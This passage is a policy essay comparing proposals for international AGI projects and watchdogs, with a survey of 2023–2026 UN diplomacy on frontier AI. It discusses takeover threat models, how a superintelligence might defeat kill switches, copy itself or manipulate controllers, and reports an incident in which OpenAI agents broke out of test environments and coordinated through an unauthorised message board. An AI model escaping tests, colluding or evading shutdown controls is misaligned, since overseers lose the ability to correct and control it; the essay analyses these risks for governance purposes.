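If every share counts, the United States needs nearly all of the other founders' 15%, or support from elsewhere, to reach the two-thirds of votes required to amend the treaty. If companies buy the whole 23% on sale and those shares are not counted, it can amend the treaty alone. It might also be able to do so from the first day, because the 23% would go on sale in stages. The United States might then start with two-thirds of the active votes and keep them until other governments had bought more than 1% of the shares.

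In the main part of his note, MacAskill would also require two-thirds of the founders to agree to a major decision, so the United States would have to persuade at least five of the other eight. That would be a substantial check, and in some of these cases the only one, but the draft treaty leaves it out.

Intelsat's rules were harder to get around. Under the 1964 rules, a decision on an important subject needed a fixed number of votes beyond those of the largest member, so the United States could never make it alone, no matter who bought shares. The 1971 agreement specified which votes made up the total and required at least four governors to agree. MacAskill's treaty could copy either rule. As proposed, its kill switches and divided model weights might restrain the United States more than its voting rules would.

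### Why the United States and its allies might join

MacAskill gives the United States several reasons to accept partners. One is that they would share the cost, although not very much of it. If a training run cost $1 trillion and each founder paid in proportion to its shares, the other eight would contribute $150 billion and the United States $520 billion. The United States would pay more if countries in good standing received their 10% free, as the plan seems to intend. Private investors now pay for American AI, so the government would be taking on a large new expense.

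Access to chips and researchers may be more persuasive. The partners could promise to supply the project first, expand production, and refuse to sell the best chips to anyone else. Foreign researchers might be more willing to work on AGI if their own countries had a say in it, and American researchers might be more willing to work for the government.

Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI or start their own AGI project. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. He admits that many of these actions are very unlikely today, but argues that countries would behave very differently if they thought AGI was close and feared losing all their power. He also thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States. The plan does ask little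 when it comes to ordinary decisions, but it is hard to believe that a president who saw AGI as the key to national security would let foreign leaders switch off American data centres.

The case for joining depends heavily on what American leaders expect from AI. MacAskill expects them to care mostly about sharing the cost if they think AI will be about as important as electricity or the internet. They might accept much larger sacrifices if they expect AI to start improving itself very quickly. He thinks an international project is more likely in the second situation, but that the situation itself is less likely. He has also become more hesitant about the idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI safe.

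The alternative for the other founders is an American AGI over which they have no control, so even a small vote and a claim on the profits would be an improvement. They could bargain best by forming a coalition before they approached Washington, as the Europeans did in 1963 and 1964. But they would give up the right to develop frontier AI without permission, in exchange for influence that depends on unfinished voting rules.

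### China and Taiwan

MacAskill leaves China out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it. China could still buy shares and vote, but it would have no kill switch and no part of the encrypted weights. If it stayed outside in good standing, its portion of the reserved 10% would be about 1% of the project, since it has roughly a sixth of the world's people. In return, it would have to keep its own models below the limit. China is unlikely to find that attractive, because it is only months behind the American developers.

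The plan relies instead on outspending China and cutting it off from AI trade if it refuses. MacAskill lists the risk of racing and conflict as a disadvantage of a project without China. Much larger training runs could also make Beijing more afraid of being left behind. He thinks a UN project would be more likely to include China, but less feasible and more exposed to Security Council deadlock.

He also excludes Taiwan as a founder, to improve the chances that China will join. Taiwan could become an ordinary member under the name Chinese Taipei, which it already uses at the World Trade Organization, and might get cheaper shares in return for making the chips. This is diplomatically sensible, but it oddly leaves the country that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips out of the group that is supposed to bargain with the United States over chips, and without the protections that the founders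 demand for themselves.

### Bostrom's alternative: sell the shares to everyone

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes international ownership without a new organisation. Ordinary companies would develop AGI, and people and governments all over the world would buy shares in them. The government of the country where a company is based would regulate it, as now. Bostrom says that this is basically the status quo, with wider ownership and stronger investor protection, and that he is not strongly convinced it is the best option.

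In one version, a single American company leads the field and the US government helps it stay ahead. Anyone could buy basic shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that have agreed to rules for responsible AI, and no country could own more than perhaps 20% of the company. In another, several companies compete. The choice depends on whether competition seems more useful than one leader's ability to slow down safely.

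Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would be fairer than a project owned by the US government. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, towards 1, when one person has everything. If the 4.2% of humanity who live in the United States owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares is between 0.90 and 0.92. The difference is small, and it probably overstates the advantage of his model, because founders and early investors own much of the leading AI companies. In the discussion of the paper, a reader who had turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic objected to rewarding people who had, in the reader's view, made a catastrophe more likely. Someone suggested in reply that governments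 could put extra taxes on enormous fortunes.

Bostrom also argues that his model would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI, would need little public money and would suit the existing companies better. Rich and powerful people in many countries would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a government takeover. MacAskill's later design has some of this advantage, since companies and individuals could invest in it without getting a vote. Bostrom accepts that a project run by governments might seem more legitimate and could spare foreign members from paying American taxes on their profits.

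The two models differ most in who makes the final decision. Under Bostrom's model, the US government could stop a company from training or releasing a model, and foreign shareholders could not overrule it. Other countries could regulate AI products at home, vote their shares and lobby Washington. They would keep the legal right to build their own AGI, and Bostrom thinks rivals such as China would probably continue to do so. No international body would have authority over anyone unless states added a separate treaty.

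The host government would give up the option of seizing the company. Bostrom thinks American property law may protect foreign partners better than a treaty could. In 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill made written agreements on atomic research, including a promise of full cooperation after the war. Congress ended that cooperation in 1946 with the law that made nuclear information secret, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. Congress can override even a formal treaty by passing a later law. But the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue.

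This is a serious weakness in MacAskill's plan, but property law would solve only part of the problem. A court can compensate shareholders for their losses years later without restoring any of their control over AGI. The government could also forbid exports or restrict how the company used its models without taking any shares. Bostrom seems to recognise this, because he suggests physical safeguards much like MacAskill's. Data centres could be spread across several countries, and the American ones could need regularly renewed permission from foreign governments to keep running. It would take two-thirds of those governments to shut them down.

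## Whether authority over AI would stay limited to AI

Kill switches and divided weights are useful only if a project's members can still stop it after it has built AGI. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) argue in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the members might not be able to, and that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if its treaty covered only AI.

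### How a project could become a government

The argument starts with control of the AGI's specification, the document that sets out how the system should behave. MacAskill and Hadshar expect the project's governing board to have the final say over the specification, including when the text is unclear or someone wants to change it. If the AGI follows it, the board controls both the AGI and the later systems it helps to build.

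The next step is an intelligence explosion that quickly turns AGI into superintelligence. The project might then have a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest the project could automate more than 99% of the economy, raise its own army, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They admit this is speculative.

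From that point the project would decide what happened to everyone else. It might give power back, for instance by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to. Governments would keep their authority over taxes, courts and borders only as long as the project allowed it, as under Bostrom's singleton.

The first step doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, but it assumes that people can make a superintelligence do what they intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that if they can't, the AI might end up ruling. One commenter on *Thoughts on AGI and world government* thought that people would stay in charge only if the AGI gave governments the means to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself.

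The second step depends almost entirely on how fast AI progress is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. If progress is slow, other governments have time to react. If it is fast but soon stops, rivals may be able to match the project's systems. And if the project needs chips or machinery from countries outside it, those countries can cut off its supply. MacAskill and Hadshar consider an intelligence explosion fairly likely, but they say nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be.

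Who runs the project also affects how easily outsiders can check its power. A government can take over a private company that is becoming too powerful. Other countries can threaten a single government's project with war, or refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment, until it shares its model weights. An international project would be harder to threaten, because it could have more military power, fewer rivals and the whole chip supply chain among its members. Adding allies therefore weakens these outside checks, although it strengthens the checks inside the project.

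### Why the lead might be too small

Rendall and colleagues also report arguments that such dominance may not happen. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their nuclear weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to erode any lead. Sceptics add that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before an army can use it.

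Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also think it is unclear whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible. The leading country would have to make retaliation tolerable, which is very hard against nuclear weapons. If a rival launched 100 warheads and defences stopped 95, five would still get through.

But a project might not need to win a war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes how a country or company could make a temporary lead permanent by buying up rare earths and the best sites for generating power, filing patents on an unprecedented scale, and shaping regulations in its own favour. Governments would have more time to respond to this than to a sudden disarming attack, but they might be less alarmed, because each purchase or patent could look like ordinary business.

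The argument is therefore a good reason to plan for a project exceeding the powers its treaty gives it, but it is weak evidence that this will happen. It applies much less to a watchdog agency, which would have no superintelligence of its own.

### Does adding governments prevent a dictatorship?

MacAskill and Hadshar worry mainly that a project that became a world government might be autocratic. They argue that several governments should share control, and illustrate the benefit with a deliberately simple model. In it, the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian aims at any one time. If *n* countries would have to work together to make the project autocratic, the chance that all their leaders have such aims is 0.2ⁿ, which is 0.16% for four countries.

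That figure is right only if a takeover requires four particular leaders to take part. Under most voting rules, any sufficiently large group could take over. MacAskill and Hadshar name eight likely members, the same countries as the founders in MacAskill's plan except New Zealand. If any four of the eight could take over, the chance that at least four leaders have authoritarian aims is 5.6%, about 35 times the earlier figure.

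The model also assumes that one leader's aims tell us nothing about another's. In practice, a war or an economic crisis could push several countries towards authoritarian leaders at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance of such a crisis, and that during it each leader has an 80% chance of authoritarian aims. To keep the average at 20%, the chance at other times must be about 13.3%. For four particular leaders, the result is then

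0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.133⁴ ≈ 4.1%

| Who could make the project autocratic | Leaders' aims independent | Shared crisis possible |
|---|---|---|
| Four particular leaders together | 0.16% | 4.1% |
| Any four of eight leaders | 5.6% | 11% |
| One leader who controls the hardware | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows why the location of the chips matters. If one country can run the AGI without the others' consent, its partners' votes provide no protection, and the risk is the same as if it had built the system alone. The danger may also come from someone who isn't a national leader, such as a company executive or a senior official. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overthrows the existing political or military authorities.

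These chances also apply only to a single moment. If all eight countries changed their leaders five times, the chance that at least four at once had leaders with authoritarian aims at some point would be about 29%, even with no shared crises. The 20% is a guess, so the exact results matter less than how quickly they change with the assumptions.

Requiring more countries to agree would lower the chance. If any six of nine founders had to cooperate, as in MacAskill's plan for unlocking the weights, it would fall to 0.3%, assuming their leaders act independently. But if changing the AI's specification also took six votes, four founders could block a correction after something had gone wrong.

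A reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note warned that voters might start treating national elections as contests for control of the project, much as Americans often vote in state elections with national politics in mind. The member countries could then behave like one electorate and fail together, so the reader wanted institutions that could survive many failures at once. Another reader pointed out that democracies have never been tested when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly.

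MacAskill and Hadshar would limit membership to democracies. In a survey they cite, 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. They would also fix each country's votes in advance, because a country might otherwise outvote all the others by creating digital citizens. Both rules might make the project safer for its members, but most people would have no vote in what could become their government.

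### Why coal and steel spread and aviation did not

International bodies have expanded beyond their original subjects even without superintelligence. In May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Less than a year later, six countries signed a treaty creating the European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952. Its executive, the High Authority, could tax coal and steel companies and fine those that broke the rules. In 1957 the same six governments agreed to create a common market covering most of their economies, and the European Union followed in 1993.

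The political scientist Ernst Haas, who studied the Community in the 1950s, called this process spillover. Abolishing steel tariffs helped trade less if railways charged extra for freight that crossed a border, so the High Authority had to take an interest in transport. Differences in taxes and wages caused similar difficulties. Companies and trade unions also began to lobby the new institutions, and some came to want those institutions to do more.

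Other scholars think Haas underestimated governments. Stanley Hoffmann argued in the 1960s that states would keep control of foreign policy and defence even if they shared economic decisions. Andrew Moravcsik later explained the main steps as bargains that governments made for their own, mostly economic, reasons. The record supports them in an important way, since each large transfer of power needed a new treaty, which governments could reject. The French parliament blocked a plan for a European army in 1954, and in 1959 governments refused the High Authority the emergency powers it wanted during a coal crisis. The expansion was also no surprise, because Schuman had presented the Community as a first step towards a European federation.

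The UN's aviation agency and the International Atomic Energy Agency have also grown, but within their own subjects. The aviation agency added standards on hijacking and aircraft emissions, and the nuclear agency gained wider powers to look for undeclared material. That is closer to what David Mitrany, a theorist of international cooperation, wanted in 1943, which was separate agencies for separate tasks, each with only the authority its task required.

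The two agencies probably stayed narrow because nearly every state is a member, including bitter rivals that agree on little else. They also cannot tax companies, and countries can follow their rules without merging their economic policies. The Coal and Steel Community, by contrast, had six neighbouring members. Several of their leaders wanted a closer union, and the coal and steel industries supplied much of the rest of the economy.

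Euratom, the nuclear community that six European states founded alongside the common market, shows that authority over one field does not automatically spread to others. It had institutions similar to the common market's and even legally owned its members' civilian plutonium and enriched uranium. But France wanted to keep its weapons programme to itself, members favoured their own reactor industries, and Euratom remained a minor body.

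A watchdog agency that certified national regulators would resemble the aviation agency. An international AGI project would be more like the Coal and Steel Community, because nearly every industry might use its product. Its board's decisions about which models to release and who got computing power would also affect jobs, energy supplies and defence, so its influence would probably spread even if AI improved slowly. European governments could refuse the next step in integration, but the world government argument concerns a project that no longer needs governments' permission.

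### A narrow mandate

The simplest limit is a written mandate that states what the body may do. Stauffacher would tie binding rules so closely to extreme risks that nobody could use them for wider regulation. The UN's scientific panel would review the rules' threshold on a fixed schedule. Members could enforce such a mandate against a watchdog agency by withholding money or refusing entry to its inspectors. But if the panel lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, the agency would gain authority over more developers even though its list of risks stayed the same.

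A written mandate is harder to enforce against a project with advanced AI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of civilian experts, with legal powers granted by Congress, for an AGI project run by the US government. The board could forbid the project to train or use a model, but it would not decide how to use AI against rivals or what to negotiate with them. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the two kinds of decision overlap, because fear of a competitor can affect how much risk seems acceptable. The proposal leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to study.

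The project's most useful feature is its early checks. It would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a model, after the first stage of training, before using the model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or computing power. Each time, the technical staff would have to show that going ahead was safe. Any staff member could also order a short pause through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people.

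People could enforce these rules because the model would not yet have the power to resist them. But an international project might not have Congress and the American courts to enforce its board's decisions. The project's members would have to agree in advance to cut off its money and chips if it ignored the board.

### A time limit

MacAskill and Hadshar favour interim terms like Intelsat's, so that people can design a better constitution later with the help of advanced AI. An expiry date alone may achieve little. The Coal and Steel Community's treaty expired after 50 years, in 2002, but by then the wider European institutions were ready to take over its work. If a project already had a decisive advantage when its treaty expired, members could renegotiate only with the project's consent.

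A time limit would be stronger if the project's equipment stopped working when it expired. For example, the project's chips could need regularly renewed permission from members, as Bostrom suggests for American data centres. Members could then stop the project by withholding permission, whereas an ordinary expiry date might depend on the project agreeing to stop. The scheme still relies on chips that a superintelligence cannot tamper with.

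### Off-switches in many hands

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence relies on divided control. It builds on the idea that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate through AI, much as nuclear powers deter attack by threatening to retaliate. Under the proposal, an international organisation would gather most of the compute for frontier AI at a few monitored sites. The organisation could use its most advanced systems only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and developing defences.

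The organisation would punish violations in stages, cutting off a country's access first to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. In turn, a group of states, perhaps 30% of them, could remotely switch off the organisation's chips. As a last resort, a single state could bomb the data centres, which the organisation would build far from cities for that reason.

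In an organisation with nine members, three could shut the project down. This makes the project easier to stop than to misuse, which is sensible. However, if hospitals and power grids came to depend on its AI, those three could also threaten a shutdown to win concessions on other issues.

Hastings-Woodhouse would protect the data centres used for training by disconnecting them from outside networks, but remote shutdown switches would then not work. A superintelligence might also find a flaw in the switches, copy itself elsewhere, or help its controllers persuade enough governments not to act.

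Bombing does not depend on the project's equipment, but few states could do it, and better defences might eventually stop them. A government that expected to lose its ability to strike would have a reason to attack early, perhaps on weak evidence. The threat of bombing could restrain a project during its early growth, but it could also make war more likely.

### Leaving the project

Britain left the European Union in 2020 and took back the legal powers it had given up. The Union had no army to prevent this, and it had always relied on national governments to carry out most of its decisions. A country could leave a watchdog agency in much the same way, as long as it could bear the loss of trade or chips.

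A country that left a project holding the only superintelligence might regain the right to build its own AGI but would have no realistic chance of catching up. For leaving to be a real option, the country would need its own chips and experts, and probably a copy of the model weights. But if every member had a copy, any of them could misuse the system or let it be stolen.

### Promises to countries outside

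MacAskill and Hadshar think the prospect of a world government could frighten other countries into stealing the model weights, cutting corners on safety or attacking the project. They therefore want non-members to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty.

Patell and Guest explain why such assurances are hard to believe. They write about promises by the United States, but an international project would face much the same difficulty. A country usually keeps its word partly because breaking it would damage its trade and reputation. Those losses matter less to a country that no longer needs other countries. Its leaders may also be replaced, or change their minds once domination becomes possible. Making large sacrifices in advance proves little, because a government that planned to dominate others would gladly make them to keep those others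 calm until it was ready.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, none of which would be enough alone. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the AI's specification, although people often find ways around such rules. The AI could also refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same rule. But if that worked, a badly chosen rule could last as long as a good one.

One of the stronger options is escrow, in which a country would keep a large share of its AI chips abroad and use them remotely. If the country attacked anyone, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The share would have to be large enough that losing it would matter even to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The country might try to capture the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host at the same time as its main target.

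If rivals doubt that anyone can gain a decisive advantage, or expect to catch up within a few years, easing their fear modestly might be enough to prevent a war. A project run by several governments might reassure them slightly more than a national one, as long as no single member could use the AI alone.

Stauffacher would give countries outside the leading group some AI capability. He notes that 118 countries belong to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance, and argues that most nations will not accept binding limits without access to the technology. Development banks could pay for regional computing centres and for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus, which anyone can adapt. Because the banks would do this work, the safety body's mandate could stay narrow. Countries would depend less on foreign suppliers for everyday services. But the open models would probably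 be much weaker than the systems the treaty restricted, and of little use against a project that had built superintelligence.

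## How governments have responded, 2023 to December 2026

No government has yet signed a treaty that would let a worldwide body restrict AI development, so nobody knows whether such a body would limit itself to AI. Since 2023, governments have held summits, appointed a panel of experts and formed rival groups. In September 2026, they argued in the UN Security Council about whether AI needs global governance at all.

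### Summits and a scientific panel

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep within them. The companies chose the limits themselves, and no outside body could enforce them.

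Safety then became less prominent. The hosts of the 2025 summit in Paris called it an "AI Action Summit", and the United States and Britain refused to sign its closing statement. The 2026 summit in New Delhi had AI's "impact" as its theme. Several governments did set up AI safety institutes during this period, but most of the institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report to the other members on what they have done. They do not have to apply the treaty to national security, and it has no inspectors. On the scale from advice to monopoly, the treaty is at the level of broad standards and self-reporting.

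The UN's own bodies have less power than that. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The panel's mandate is to write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but not tell states what to do about it. The resolution that created the panel also set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others compare their approaches. Neither body may deal with military AI.

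The panel works quickly by UN standards. Guterres introduced its preliminary report at a recorded UN briefing before the first Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The co-chairs, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the findings. In September the panel published a brief on the risk of losing control of AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the panel's account of the attack on Hugging Face: OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

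Such an expert account gives governments a common set of facts, which they would need for any later agreement. But the panel cannot demand a company's records. Guterres could only encourage experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The United States opposed even a panel that only advises. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

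### Rival groups around Beijing and Washington

China has been building its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, to be headquartered in Shanghai. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony, although the organisation is not part of the UN.

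China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI. That suggests it would sit near the advisory end of the scale, since a state can cooperate without admitting inspectors or limiting its developers. It also fits the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, in which China supported talks within the UN about an international AI institution and asked countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI products.

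The organisation would become more important if it set technical standards. Members that buy Chinese models could adopt the standards together, and foreign companies might have to follow them to sell in those countries. It would still be a poor watchdog, because China is the only founder with developers near the frontier. The other members would have little leverage over China, which hosts the organisation, and none over American companies.

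The United States prefers to spread its standards by selling its technology. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an executive order of July 2025 that aims to have other countries adopt American AI and the standards and governance models that come with it. A country that buys American AI does not join an organisation or give up legal authority by doing so, but its choices may narrow as its hospitals and ministries come to rely on one supplier.

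The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group that includes Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Britain. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes the group's aim as making Western supply chains for AI and semiconductors less dependent on China. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, criticised "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, and said each country should choose its AI suppliers according to its own needs and the market.

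Several members of Pax Silica make the chips and machinery that Belfield's agreement would withhold from states without adequate regulation, and MacAskill's project would depend on many of the same countries. Pax Silica has no authority over AI developers. Its members are already coordinating their supply chains for commercial and strategic reasons, under American leadership. If the United States ever wanted an international safety agency with control over chips, the group could supply much of the leverage, though China would have good reason to see the agency as another way to contain it.

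### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the most prominent appeal by governments so far for a new AI institution. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, asks companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

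An institution could "enable verification" by publishing test methods for national institutes to use, or by sending its own inspectors into data centres. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, so he seems to have something like the second in mind. But the signatories promised only to explore the idea, so a government could sign without accepting either version.

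The power to convene states is limited. If a model in training passed a test showing that it could do most of an AI researcher's work, the institution would call a meeting. Training could continue while governments talked, unless the developer's own government stopped it. The institution would also have to learn that the model had crossed the threshold, through either honest reporting or access to unreleased models. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call does not specify the thresholds, create an agency or make testing compulsory worldwide.

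Twenty-two leaders signed the Call at its launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. By November, more than 30 countries had backed the Call, according to Regroup Playbook. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent at the launch.

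The countries that signed at the launch would bear little of the burden of a strict agency, because the leading frontier developers are based elsewhere, but they have most of the usual reasons to want one. In The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that AI's risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require cooperation. The signatories also said that stronger oversight must not widen the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. Poorer countries would probably insist on that before accepting limits on a technology they had barely begun to use.

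Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He says a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

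Spielkamp is probably right that this would be quicker. After the intrusions at Hugging Face and on the Australian government portal, for example, prosecutors could have investigated without waiting for a treaty. But European and American law applies to Chinese developers only when they do business or cause harm in Europe or the United States, and neither gives the US government any assurance that the Chinese government is restraining its own companies. Criminal law also usually applies after somebody has done harm, which is too late for the catastrophes the agency's supporters fear most.

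Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, also raised a slower but more formal option. He told the General Assembly that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, and perhaps an institution to set technical standards. States that sign a framework convention agree on goals and a way to keep negotiating, and leave binding limits for later. Members of the 1992 climate convention, for example, agreed on their first binding emission targets in 1997, and those took effect in 2005. If AI negotiations took as long, binding limits under a convention signed in 2027 would take effect in 2040.

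By 2026, AI had become one of the General Assembly's main subjects. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 speeches in that year's debate mentioned it, up from five in 2022. The speakers wanted different things. Regroup Playbook's list of their proposals includes a UN convention from Türkiye, global principles from Britain, and an agreement on autonomous weapons from Austria.

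### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, convened a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation describes this as its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international peace and security because it gives more people access to dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry.

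The Security Council can, in principle, impose binding measures on every UN member, so it could order states to limit AI training without negotiating a treaty. But any of the five permanent members could veto such an order, and in September the Council only heard briefings.

Bengio warned the Council about catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Without a common definition, one company could report an agent's escape from a test as a serious incident while a rival recorded the same thing as an ordinary bug.

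Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. He called for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, quick reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. He also said that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. In 2023 he had wanted an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. According to press accounts of the 2026 meeting, he asked governments to set standards and share information, which would leave each government in charge of its own companies.

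Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Countries could agree to this easily because they already ban the weapons themselves, but the existing treaty has no inspectors, and a new agreement would have the same weakness. Amodei also proposed evaluation and verification systems that states could use to assess what frontier models can do. If these systems let outsiders test unreleased models, they would go further than anything else the executives asked for.

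The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports both statements but does not mention either country offering to give up any power. Both countries host important developers, with Google DeepMind headquartered in London and Mistral in Paris.

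China sounded more welcoming than the United States. Fu Cong called for better regulation, emergency responses and cross-border cooperation, and for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". The term "consensus-based" is important because consensus gives every member a veto. China would accept an institution that discussed AI and perhaps set common standards, but it would not be bound by decisions it had opposed. The Soviet Union took a similar position in 1946, when it came to accept some international inspection but refused to let other powers vote to punish it.

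### The American case against a global regulator

The Trump administration has consistently opposed global authority over AI. In September 2025 its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" over AI (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology, and Kratsios repeated the point in the Security Council the next day.

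One of his reasons concerns democracy. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* quotes him as saying that Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf, and that other countries "should do the same for your people". This is a serious argument against most designs for an international body, because American voters could not remove an agency's director as they can a president who regulates AI badly, and many of the governments voting in the agency would be unelected. Certification answers part of the objection because national parliaments would still write the laws. It does less for people harmed by a foreign company's AI, since Australians, for example, cannot vote for the officials who supervise OpenAI.

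Kratsios also doubts that the UN is competent. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he told the Council, according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wants international bodies to share good practices so that each country can build its own expertise. Many supporters of an agency would agree that expertise has to come first, and Belfield's agency would grow out of national safety institutes. But the argument also applies to most national regulators, and a small country might find it easier to share experts with others than to recruit enough of its own.

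The administration also distrusts the rules that an international body might write. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by CSIS, says that many international efforts promote "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and are open to Chinese influence. An agency that dealt only with extreme risks would have little room for cultural agendas. Chinese influence is harder to avoid, because the agency could restrain China only by including it, which would mean giving it some say.

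After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump told reporters that he would rather not "integrate" with China on AI because the United States was far ahead: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He told the General Assembly that he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution. His administration does accept some supervision of AI. It has worked with developers on testing new models, and Trump promised to watch the technology closely through the Justice Department.

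A country with a large and lasting lead has little to gain from limits that apply equally to everyone. But a lead can also be a reason to negotiate early, as the United States did with Intelsat. ChinaTalk puts Chinese developers only months behind, so America's lead in AI may not last as long as its lead in satellites did. A lead over China also does not protect Americans from an accident in an American laboratory.

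### When another government controls access

Countries can follow Kratsios's advice to regulate at home only if they have AI models to regulate. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although an executive order issued that month disclaims any licensing requirement.

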